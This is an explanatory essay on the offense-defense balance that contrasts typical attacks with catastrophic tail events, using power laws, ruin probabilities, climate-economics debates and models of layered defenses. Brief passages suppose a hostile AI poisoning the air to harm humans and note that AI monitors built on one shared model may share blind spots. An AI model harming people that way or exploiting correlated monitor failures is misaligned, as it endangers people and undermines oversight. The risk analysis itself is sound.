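# Offense-defense balance for typical attacks and for catastrophic ones

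## Two ways to judge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. People usually measure it by comparing what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. Political scientists developed the concept to explain when states go to war, and it is now also applied to computer security, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. In all these fields, saying that defense has the advantage can mean either that most attacks fail or that the victim would survive even the worst attack. The first can be true without the second, and some of the disagreement about catastrophic risk from AI comes from people addressing one of these claims when their opponents mean the other.

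### From armies to software

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, an essay about AI takeover, describes a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the seminal work on the subject. Jervis wrote about the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbors less safe. How bad the dilemma gets depends partly on whether it is easier to take ground or to hold it. One way to judge this is to ask whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend less, all states can be fairly safe at once.

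By the 1990s, critics complained that the theory had no agreed definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, responded by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio is better for the defender. In a 2026 essay, The Course Correct applies this definition to invented countries. Seizing half of a mountainous neighbor costs the invader three times what the neighbor spends to prevent it, a ratio of 3:1. With the same countries and weapons, the defender loses this advantage if the invader wants the whole country. The ratio falls to 1:1 because the neighbor has too few people to cover all its ground.

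Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, applied the concept to cyberattacks. There too, a single figure for the balance obscures large differences between defenders. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, distinguish the large technology companies that look for flaws in their own code from the many firms that run old software and patch it late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Research on what the best-equipped defenders could do is of limited use to other defenders.

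Writers on AI often don't distinguish between the frequency and severity of attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a shift toward offense makes harms "more likely or more damaging", which is accurate but doesn't specify which. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes closer to separating them. It argues that AI is often offense-dominant, but it proposes stopping the spread of dual-use technology (useful for both attack and defense) that is catastrophic as well as offense-dominant. Its leading example is biology, where a pathogen can copy itself and spread long before anyone has a cure.

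### Most attacks, or the worst one

The typical-case balance is who has the advantage judging by most attacks, or by average damage. The tail-case balance is who has the advantage judging by how likely and how large the worst outcomes are. Stopping 99 of every 100 threats is good for a spam filter, because the junk message that gets through takes a second to delete, but terrible for a dam, because the flood that gets through endangers everyone living below it.

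London's air defenses in the summer of 1944 show how much the two measures can differ. Time's *World Battlefronts: Battle of England: The Score for Robots* gave the British count for the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb. Germany launched 8,000 in 80 days, of which 2,300 reached British targets, and they killed 5,817 people. The defenses improved over that period, and on August 28 they shot down 97 of the 101 bombs that approached England. Four reached London, and the city kept functioning. A year later the atomic bomb existed, and four of those would have wrecked the city even with the same guns, fighters and 96 percent interception rate.

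In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) saw no good reason to expect a specific defense against the atomic bomb. He concluded that postwar safety would have to come from an aggressor's fear of retaliation. He wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but "from now on" it "must be to avert them".

Casualties can also be high when the defense has the advantage. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns stopped attack after attack, so the defense was winning by the usual test, but the casualties were horrendous. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that the theory predicts longer wars where defense is stronger, which could raise death rates. A cost ratio for taking territory covers only whether an attack succeeds, not how much damage it does.

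### The statistics of rare damage

A distribution gives the possible outcomes and how often each occurs. Its median is the middle outcome, so half of all attacks do less damage and half do more. Its mean is the average, which is total damage divided by the number of attacks. Other quantiles are like the median but divide the attacks at a different share. For example, 99 in 100 attacks do less damage than the 99 percent quantile.

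For human height, it hardly matters which of these one uses. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. Among American towns and cities, the largest has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest. The average American settlement had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) write in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that this average is not useful for most purposes, because a large part of the population lives in cities that are orders of magnitude bigger.

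City sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large cases are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution (where each equal step up in size cuts the frequency by the same factor). The best-known heavy-tailed form is the power law:

$$P(\text{damage} \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-a}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ is the size at which the pattern starts, and $a$ is the tail exponent. A smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. Damage at least ten times a given size is a tenth as frequent when $a = 1$ and a hundredth as frequent when $a = 2$. The usual alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. Its tail is also long, but it thins out increasingly fast and eventually drops below any power law.

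The formula gives the following figures when the smallest damage counts as 1.

| Tail exponent a | Median | Mean | Worst 1 in 100 does at least | Worst 1 in 10,000 does at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22 | 464 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66 | about 4,300 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | infinite | 316 | 100,000 |

The medians barely differ, so someone who studied only ordinary attacks would have trouble telling the top row from the bottom one. But the one-in-ten-thousand attack is more than 4,000 times worse in the bottom row.

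We can see why the mean can be infinite by sorting damage into bands, each ten times larger than the last. Moving up one band multiplies the damage by 10 and the frequency by $10^{-a}$, so each band adds $10^{1-a}$ times as much to the mean as the band below it. If $a$ is above 1, these contributions shrink and their sum is finite. If $a$ is 1 or less, they never shrink and the sum has no limit. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is finite only when $a$ is above 2, because it averages squared distances from the mean. Any real record still has a finite mean, but in Newman's account the mean of one record is not a reliable guide to the mean of the next, because a record's mean must occasionally be huge.

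Researchers write the exponent in several ways, and a reader who confuses them can be off by one, which is enough to make an infinite mean look finite. Newman and Clauset and colleagues report a density exponent α, which describes how common damage of about size $x$ is. The exponent for damage of size $x$ or more is one lower, so $a = α − 1$. Newman's α of 2.30 for American cities becomes $a = 1.30$, so the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. The 1.83 for solar flares becomes $a = 0.83$, so neither is finite. Specialists in extreme values tend to report a shape parameter ξ instead, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. When ξ is positive, the tail falls off as $x^{-1/ξ}$, so $a = 1/ξ$. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) uses μ for $a$.

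Estimating $a$ is harder than converting it. The standard error is roughly $a/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ events in the tail, so a hundred large attacks might give 1.1 plus or minus 0.11, which leaves open whether the mean is finite. The older method of fitting a straight line to a logarithmic plot does worse. On a million artificial numbers with a true α of 2.5, Newman got 2.26 that way, with a stated error of only 0.02. These estimates also assume that the tail follows a power law. Clauset and colleagues write that researchers can "rarely, if ever, be certain" of that, and when they tested 24 data sets that others had thought followed power laws, they ruled the power law out for some. A log-normal can look much like a power law over the range of the data but give different probabilities for damage larger than any yet seen.

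### The claim and the main reply

In its strongest form, the claim is that defenders could stop nearly every attack, improve every year and hold average damage down, while attackers kept the advantage in the rare events that matter most. Part of the case is arithmetic. With $a = 1.1$, the worst 1 percent of attacks do about 66 percent of all the damage, so a defense that stopped the other 99 percent would still leave about two-thirds of the damage.

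The rest of the case concerns ruin, an outcome from which the victim, or humanity, cannot recover. An average over many rounds is useful only to those who survive to the next one. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that if killing everyone is orders of magnitude worse than killing half, the maximum harm deserves attention as well as the median and the mean. An attacker also doesn't need a lasting advantage. Stronger neighbors have wiped out many societies during temporary periods of offense dominance. An AI system with goals hostile to ours might not even need to protect itself from its own weapons, as attackers usually do, because it could, for example, poison the air without being harmed. The Course Correct observes that technologies usually become safer as people build early versions and correct them, but defenders cannot safely learn this way when an early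 failure could be the catastrophe.

The first of these two essays concedes that the death tolls of past wars have barely reached 1 percent of humanity and that, judging by that record, a war that kills nearly everyone is not likely.

The main reply is that heavy tails in real data don't continue indefinitely. According to *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, most data that resemble a power law do so only over a finite range of sizes, often with an upper cutoff. Wildfires on American federal land span six orders of magnitude in area, and Newman thinks they could follow a power law that falls off exponentially at the largest sizes. Fires run out of forest, and people fight big ones harder than small ones. Attacks face similar limits. People stay home in an epidemic, companies disconnect their networks, states retaliate, and most attackers don't want to destroy the world they live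 in. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, whose essay prompted the one on AI takeover, adds that an attacker who invents a weapon must expect rivals to copy it, and so has a strong reason to look for a defense. If these limits keep damage well short of ruin, then extending a curve from small attacks up to extinction predicts events that cannot happen, and a defender who wins against typical attacks prevents most of the possible harm.

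The mean therefore depends heavily on where damage is capped. With $a = 0.8$, as in the bottom row of the table, the mean is 46 if damage can never exceed 100,000 times the smallest attack, and 496 if the cap is 10 billion times the smallest attack. The median is 2.4 in both cases, and ordinary attacks provide almost no information about which cap is correct. A physical limit on damage is also little reassurance if that limit is the whole human population.

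Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, each with different limits. Formal models can show that, under certain assumptions, a defender may win on average but lose in rare, extreme cases, but they can't show that the assumptions hold. Records of terrorism, war, epidemics and cyberattacks supply real frequencies, but they contain few large events and cannot include human extinction. Histories of particular disasters explain how good defenses gave way, but they are a biased sample because historians seldom write about attacks that failed early. The most direct evidence on what limits attacks comes from how attackers behave and how societies respond once an attack is under way, but it covers only the attackers and societies that have existed so far. Engineers can test protective measures, but mostly at a scale far below catastrophe. Expert forecasts can cover events for which there are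 no past outcomes to check them against. Tests and incidents involving AI cover only a few years, and the systems have often changed by the time anyone repeats a test.

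## Expected damage and the chance of ruin

Suppose that every successful attack kills at least 10 people, and that the death toll follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1.4. These numbers are invented to make it easy to calculate how far the typical case and the tail case can diverge. The mean toll is 10 × 1.4/0.4 = 35 deaths. The chance that an attack kills more than 10,000 people is $(10{,}000/10)^{-1.4}$, or about 6.3 in 100,000. Assume that the victim never recovers from an attack that large. Real countries have recovered from far worse, so the threshold is only a placeholder for whatever loss would be permanent.

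### Blocking and capping

The defender can spend money on blocking, which reduces the number of successful attacks, or on capping, which limits the damage each successful attack can do. Suppose blocking would stop 90 percent of attacks at random, capping would limit every attack to 10,000 deaths, and attackers will try 50,000 times.

| Defense | Expected deaths per attempt | Expected deaths over 50,000 attempts | Chance of at least one attack above 10,000 |
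|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 1.75 million | 96% |
| Blocking 90% | 3.5 | 175,000 | 27% |
| Capping at 10,000 | 33.4 | 1.67 million | 0 |
| Both | 3.3 | 167,000 | 0 |

Blocking is about ten times better on average, but it leaves a 27 percent chance of ruin. Capping eliminates the chance of ruin but barely lowers the average toll, partly because the attacks it affects are rare and partly because each still kills 10,000 people. Someone who looked only at the last column would choose capping and accept about 1.5 million more expected deaths, which is a terrible choice if the victim could have recovered from a toll of 20,000.

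How well blocking works also depends on how often attackers try. If cheaper weapons let them try ten times as often, blocking 90 percent of 500,000 attempts lets through 50,000 attacks, as many as when there was no defense, and the chance of ruin goes back to 96 percent. To hold that chance to 1 percent, the defender would have to block 99.7 percent of 50,000 attempts, or 99.97 percent of 500,000. A perfect cap works equally well for any number of attempts.

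But real caps sometimes fail. If this one failed in 1 of every 100 attacks that tested it, the chance of ruin over 50,000 attempts would be about 3 percent. If it failed in 1 of 10, the chance would be 27 percent, the same as with blocking, and the average damage would be far higher. The advantage of capping therefore depends on whether the cap holds in the attacks it is meant for, which are also the ones defenders get the least practice with.

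### How much of the average is in the tail

The share of expected damage from attacks larger than $c$ is $(c/x_{\min})^{-(a-1)}$. If $c$ is 10,000 deaths and $x_{\min}$ is 10, this share rises quickly as the tail gets heavier.

| Tail exponent a | Mean deaths per attack | Attacks above 10,000, per 100,000 | Share of expected deaths from those attacks | Mean after capping at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
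| 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 1.4 | 35 | 6.3 | 6% | 33.4 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 25 | 25% | 47 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 50 | 50% | 60 |

A defender who cares about the mean can ignore the tail when the exponent is 2. When it is 1.1, the deadliest 1 in 2,000 attacks account for half of the expected deaths, and capping alone cuts the mean by almost half. Expected damage and the chance of ruin differ less in this case because the mean depends mostly on rare events.

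Expected damage also becomes nearly impossible to observe. At an exponent of 1.1, attacks that kill more than 10,000 people make up half of the expected damage, but about 6 in 10 records of 1,000 attacks each would include none of them. The statistician Taleb (2020) calculates that with an exponent of about 1.13, an average needs $10^{14}$ observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. He advises against forecasting averages even for exponents up to 2.5. He also warns against crossing a river that is "4 feet deep on average", since it may be much deeper in places.

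When the tail exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite in theory, but the size of the population keeps it finite in practice. An apparently infinite mean therefore doesn't justify unlimited spending on defense, though it does imply that the average of past events is probably below the true mean.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, show how to correct for this. Their record of 72 epidemics looks like a sample from a distribution with an infinite mean. They transform the data so that the world population corresponds to infinity, fit the tail of the transformed data, and convert the result back. The corrected mean is about 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with a plain average of 4.9 million. The correction depends on the assumption that the same curve continues up to the world population. This can't be tested with data, because a tail that ends at the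 world population and an endless one look alike until deaths get close to that limit.

### Repeated attempts

The chances of ruin in the first table come from a short formula. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of causing ruin, the victim gets through one attempt with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the victim gets through $n$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one ruinous event is the remainder:

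$$P(\text{ruin}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is small, the chance of ruin is close to $1 - e^{-np}$, so only the product $np$ matters. With 90 percent blocking, $p$ is 6.3 in a million, and 50,000 attempts give $np = 0.32$ and a 27 percent chance of ruin.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case for precaution on this formula in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Taking a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin once seems reasonable, and so does taking each further risk of the same size. But after 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63 percent, and it keeps rising toward certainty. They conclude that where there is a genuine risk of total ruin, people should treat the ruin as inevitable.

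That conclusion is too strong if the risk falls over time. If the chance of ruin is 1 percent in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the chance of ruin over all future time is only about 2 percent. The formula does show that even a small risk makes ruin almost certain eventually if it stays constant, and that a defender who faces more attempts every year has to improve every year just to keep the risk from rising.

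The formula also assumes independence, which a shared failure (one cause that defeats many defenses or victims at once) would violate. If the 90 percent blocking comes from a single system that has a 10 percent chance of being useless for the whole period, the expected number of successful attacks stays the same. The chance of at least one attack above 10,000 deaths falls from 27 to about 10 percent, but if one happens, about two more are likely in the same period. This lowers the risk for a victim that one such attack would destroy, but raises it for a victim that could survive one but not three.

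### Losses that end the game

The expected deaths in the first table are too high because they include deaths from attacks that come after one the victim doesn't survive.

A gambling example shows how misleading expected values can be. In each round, a player has a 99 percent chance of gaining 5 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The expected gain per round is almost 4 percent, so by that measure the player should keep playing. After 100 rounds, the average wealth in a large group of players is 48 times their stake, but 63 percent have nothing and the rest have about 131 times their stake. After 500 rounds, the average is more than 200 million times the stake, and fewer than 1 in 100 players have any money.

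The average across the crowd is correct, and an insurer that pooled the players' winnings would receive it, but a single player never does. Humanity is in the position of a single player because it has nobody to pool with. Ordinary losses even out over time because a good year can make up for a bad one, but no later gain can make up for a total loss. Taleb and his co-authors call ruin an absorbing barrier, meaning a state that a process can enter but never leave.

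### Arguments for treating ruin separately

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for perhaps a billion years. On this view, even an accurate death toll understates the harm of extinction, because it leaves out the descendants who would never be born.

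Taleb and colleagues make a similar argument in terms of risk. Destroying all of a system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. If the harm from ruin lasts forever, they argue, it is infinite, so the expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis is then useless, and that the only acceptable strategy is to avoid actions that could cause ruin.

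The best-known formal argument comes from the economics of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked what a society should pay to avoid a disaster whose probability nobody can estimate well. He starts from an analyst who believes that outcomes follow a bell curve but has to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, and may guess too low. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve that looks almost like the bell curve in the middle but has a power-law tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount gets rid of it.

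Weitzman then adds the usual assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to the poor than to the rich. In the standard formula, the value of that extra unit rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The bell curve in his model describes the logarithm of consumption, so as disasters get larger, their probability falls as a power law while the harm grows exponentially. Because the harm eventually grows faster than the probability falls, one guaranteed unit of future consumption becomes infinitely valuable, and society should be willing to give up nearly everything to secure it. Weitzman named this result the dismal theorem.

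He didn't take the infinity literally, and to get usable numbers he put a finite price on the end of civilization, modeled on the sums people accept for small risks to their own lives. If the price is 100 times consumption, roughly the usual estimate for one human life, a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe justifies giving up 33 percent of consumption to prevent it. That share rises to about 83 percent at a price of 1,000 times consumption and 98 percent at 10,000 times. The result depends almost entirely on the price, and nobody knows which price is right.

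### Objections

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the result holds only under limited conditions, which he sets out in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). A heavy tail alone does not produce the infinity. The value of an extra unit of consumption must also rise without limit as consumption nears zero, and fast enough to outpace the falling probabilities. Nordhaus sees no reason to believe that this value rises without limit. If it did, a society that could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion would have to pay whether the chance of impact was $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-1,000,000}$, and no society does or should behave that way.

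The most serious problem with treating ruin as infinitely bad is that anyone who can describe a way for the world to end, and can't be shown that its probability is exactly zero, can claim the whole budget. Options also can't be ranked, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of ruin and therefore has infinite expected damage. Taleb and his co-authors avoid part of the difficulty by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But that requires a threshold, and somebody has to decide which risks fall below it.

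However, the risks in serious dispute are much larger than the asteroid's. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that climate scientists use "extremely unlikely" for anything up to 5 percent. People routinely insure themselves against risks of that size, he points out, such as car crashes. He attributes around half or more of the expected loss from climate change to such outcomes. The 27 percent in the first table is not tiny either, even though the chance per attempt is only 6.3 in a million.

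In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compared two distributions for global warming that both gave about a 10 percent chance of 4.5°C or more. The heavy-tailed one gave a 4.1 percent chance of exceeding 10°C, and the thin-tailed one 0.67 percent. He then limited the harm by assuming that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising once warming reaches some temperature. For any such temperature up to nearly 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution justified more spending, because it made moderately bad warming more likely. So whether a heavy tail should worry a defender more also depends on the point at which the harm stops growing.

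Nordhaus also looked for the heavy tail in economic history. For 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated an exponent of about 4.2 for all large falls in output and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. Using an exponent of 3 as an example, he calculated that the dismal theorem would hold only if people's coefficient of risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than normal. This seems to me the weakest part of his reply.

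His formula uses a density exponent, but the estimates appear to be exponents for falls of a given size or more, so 1 must be added to them before they are used in the formula. If so, a coefficient of 3 would be enough, which is within the usual range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives.

He also argues, more plausibly, that a tail matters to a decision only if the decision can change it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their enormous expected damage would be irrelevant to the choice between policies. Likewise, if neither blocking nor capping worked against attacks that kill more than 10,000 people, the defender should choose between them by their effect on smaller attacks.

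Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) had answered the first version of these criticisms. His main concern was that economists can remove the infinity by limiting the harm or cutting off the tail, but the result is still a large number that depends on where the cut falls. He wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis and to be more open about how fragile its results are. He also argued that it matters whether a mistake can be reversed. Waiting to see how bad things get is sensible for a pollutant that clears quickly, but about a fifth of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 1,000 years.

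Precaution has costs too, and they add up. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10 percent of GDP if it were the only one. Preventing all of them would take 120 percent of GDP. Precautions can also create new dangers, as Taleb and colleagues acknowledge. In response to the objection that their principle would paralyze society, they limit it to harm that can spread through a whole system. It doesn't cover crossing the road carelessly, for example, because one person's carelessness doesn't cause everyone else to be run over.

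Which harms can spread like that is still a matter of judgment. Taleb and his co-authors put genetically modified crops in the forbidden class because the plants can spread uncontrollably and nobody can recall them. Weitzman thought a disaster from such crops extremely unlikely, though his theorem is often taken as support for precaution. He reasoned that countless mutations have already occurred in nature, and that wild plants are the ones that outcompeted the rest.

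### Putting a price on ruin

Expected damage can include ruin if the loss from ruin is given a finite value. In the example, suppose every attack above 10,000 deaths adds an extra loss, measured in deaths, for everything the victim loses by never recovering. Expected damage per attempt is then 3.5 deaths plus 6.3 millionths of the extra loss with blocking, and 33.4 deaths with capping. The two are equal when the extra loss is about 4.7 million deaths. Above that, capping has lower expected damage as well as a lower chance of ruin.

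Much of the dispute is therefore about what people leave out when they calculate expected damage. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) shows that even a modest dollar value on human life can justify a lot of spending. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even without counting future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. His argument doesn't require treating ruin as infinitely bad or giving it a separate rule, but it does require a probability, and the 1 percent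 risk is an assumption.

Counting future generations makes a much larger difference when the probability of extinction is tiny. Suppose the curve with an exponent of 1.4 continued to human extinction. An attack would then have about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people, which adds only 0.003 to the mean of 35 deaths. For extinction to count as much as all other damage combined, it would have to count as the loss of about 13,000 times the present population. That is roughly the number of people who would live over the next million years if the population stayed at 8 billion and lives lasted 80 years. The arithmetic is correct whether someone agrees with Parfit, and so regards a million years as a low estimate, or counts only people now alive, and so ignores extinction in this example.

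If a catastrophe is assigned a finite loss, a small enough probability makes the risk hardly count, however terrible the outcome. Chichilnisky (2009), in *Catastrophic risks*, objects to standard expected utility theory for this reason, arguing that its axioms make it insensitive to rare events. But if there is no limit on how bad an outcome can be, rare disasters can dominate the calculation. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply.

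Reporting the chance of ruin alongside expected damage is useful because people disagree about how likely ruin is and how bad it would be. If everyone agreed on both and calculated expected damage over the whole future instead of one attack at a time, a separate measure would add nothing to the decision. Most published averages, such as deaths per attack or losses per breach, include no estimate of how bad ruin would be. A defender who reports only that expected deaths have fallen from 35 to 3.5 per attempt leaves out the 27 percent chance of ruin. Giving both figures lets readers judge for themselves how bad ruin would be.

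## Models of attack and defense

In the earlier example, blocking stopped 90 percent of attacks at random, so attacks of every size, including the largest, became ten times rarer. But a defense can stop nearly all attacks and leave the largest ones as frequent as before. This can happen when many defenses fail for the same reason, or when the most destructive attackers are the hardest to stop.

### The weakest defender and the best one

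Economists usually assume that people's contributions to a shared good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) examines two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful member of the group provides. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets as much as the most successful member provides. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) illustrates the rules with a city's walls. If a single wall varies in height, its lowest point matters most, but if there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

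Suppose 100 laboratories keep a pathogen that would spread worldwide if it escaped. In 99 of them the chance of an escape is 1 in 10,000 a year, and in the last it is 1 in 10. If the 99 careful laboratories become ten times safer, a survey of typical laboratories would show a tenfold reduction in risk, but the chance of at least one escape in a year would fall only from 10.9 to 10.1 percent.

The rules also affect how much people are willing to do. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful member, so in Varian's model the defender who benefits least relative to the burden of being careful sets the level for everyone. Reliability tends to fall as more defenders join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care burdensome. Under the best-shot rule, most people leave the work to somebody else. Hirshleifer concluded that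 the shortfall in protection is worse under this rule than when efforts add up, and milder under the weakest-link rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the predicted pattern in experiments.

In these models, free-riding makes it harder to limit a catastrophe, because some of the protections that would do so are best-shot goods, meaning that the best single contribution sets the level of protection for everyone. One effective vaccine is enough for everybody, for example, so each country is tempted to wait for another to develop it. The models assume that contributions are voluntary, though, and governments can tax people to pay for vaccines.

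### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* asks who gains when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. In its model of cyberattacks, a system has $N$ undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them at random, while the defender finds $D$ and repairs them. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

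If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender hasn't found. The number peaks at 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. At first the two searches rarely overlap, so more searching mostly helps the attacker. Later the defender has found most of the flaws, so the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern for armies on a border, where small forces leave gaps and large ones can cover the whole front.

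The expected number of usable flaws can fall sharply while the attacker is still likely to have one. When each side has found 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has 0.99 usable flaws on average, far below the peak of 25, but still has a 99 percent chance of having found the one flaw the defender missed. If a single flaw is enough for a catastrophe, the defender gets almost no benefit until the last one is repaired. A weaker attacker who had found only 10 flaws would have a 10 percent chance of having found that last one.

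The model covers a single round and assumes that nobody introduces new flaws and that the two searches are independent. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. The pattern also requires that a defender can eventually cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this for missile defense, because interceptors would interfere with each other. If defenders fire two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting, 1 percent of the missiles get through, which is 1 missile in an attack of 100 and 100 missiles in an attack of 10,000.

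### Layers that fail together

If three layers of defense each miss 10 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1 attack in 1,000 gets through all three. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn 2025) generalizes this to $n$ layers that each miss a share $p$ of attacks. Each attempt succeeds with probability $p^n$, which replaces the chance per attempt in the formula for repeated attempts. When $p$ is 10 percent, one additional layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. Lohn concludes that small improvements in defense could offset exponential growth in the number of attacks.

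This conclusion depends on the layers failing independently. The next table shows what happens if some of each layer's misses have a single shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password that opens every layer. Each layer still misses 10 percent of attacks overall.

| Share of each layer's misses due to the shared cause | Attacks that pass 3 layers | Attacks that pass 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
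| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | about 1 in 500 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 93 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 100% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Seven more layers make the defense ten million times better in the top row and at most about twice as good in the others.

Layers of defense can fail together even when they have no part in common, because the shared cause can be the attacker's skill. Suppose 9 in 10 attackers are so unskilled that any layer stops them, and the rest are skilled enough to get past every layer. Each layer then misses 10 percent of attacks, and so do all the layers together, even if three different companies built them on different principles.

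If monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, averaging the readings of any number of monitors is no more accurate than averaging those of five independent monitors (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*). The paper applies this to AI monitors built on the same underlying model, which may share a blind spot.

### How attackers find the shared failure

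An attacker can search for a weakness shared by every layer of defense, while an accident hits one only by chance. Suppose that only 1 of 1,000 methods of attack gets past every layer. A random fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through the same way. An attacker who never repeats a failed method has a 50 percent chance of finding the one that works within 500 tries, and can then use it against everyone with the same defenses.

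Attackers can also beat the layers of a defense one at a time. Lohn models an attacker who, after getting past a layer once, can always get past it again. With three layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks, this attacker needs about 30 tries on average, while an attacker who has to beat all three in the same try needs 1,000. With fifteen layers that each miss 5 percent, the first attacker needs about 300 tries and the second needs about 30 billion billion.

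Defenders therefore have to detect the attempts of an attacker who learns. Lohn calculates that if they detect 5 percent of attempts on the fifteen layers and repair every broken layer whenever they catch someone, there is less than a 5 percent chance that any of 100,000 such attackers will get through. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about 1 in 100 million. These figures assume that defenders have an independent chance of detecting each attempt, but they have no chance of detecting attempts that an attacker practices on a private copy of the same software.

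Shared systems are also more rewarding to attack. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker can easily harm one victim or attack a system on which many users depend. The shared system is better protected, and attacking it brings a greater risk of retaliation. But the harm grows with the number of users while the difficulty and risk don't, so beyond some number the shared system becomes the better target. With their illustrative figures, that threshold is 36 users for a profit-seeking attacker, who gains only if the victim survives well enough to pay or be robbed again, and 5 users for an attacker who seeks destruction. Defenders can raise the threshold by protecting the shared system better or making retaliation more likely.

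Nagaraj and Lee also argue that detection can push attackers toward routes that nobody monitors. In their example, as spending on detection rises, the share of the attacker's effort going into unmonitored routes grows from 14 to 99.8 percent, and the harm done through those routes more than doubles. This result assumes that the attacker's total effort is fixed, and an attacker who gives up when the easy routes close does less harm overall.

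### Two kinds of attacker

A good defense can leave the tail unchanged even without shared failures. Suppose 99.9 percent of attacks are profit-seeking and do an average of 10 units of damage, and never more than 100. The other 0.1 percent are destruction-seeking, and their damage follows a power law that starts at 100 units, with a tail exponent of 1.1 and no upper limit. The defense stops 99.9 percent of the profit-seeking attacks and none of the destruction-seeking ones.

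| Per million attempts | No defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Successful profit-seeking attacks | 999,000 | 999 |
| Successful destruction-seeking attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average damage per attempt | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| Average damage per successful attack | 11.1 | 555 |
| Chance of at least one attack above 1 million units | 3.9% | 3.9% |

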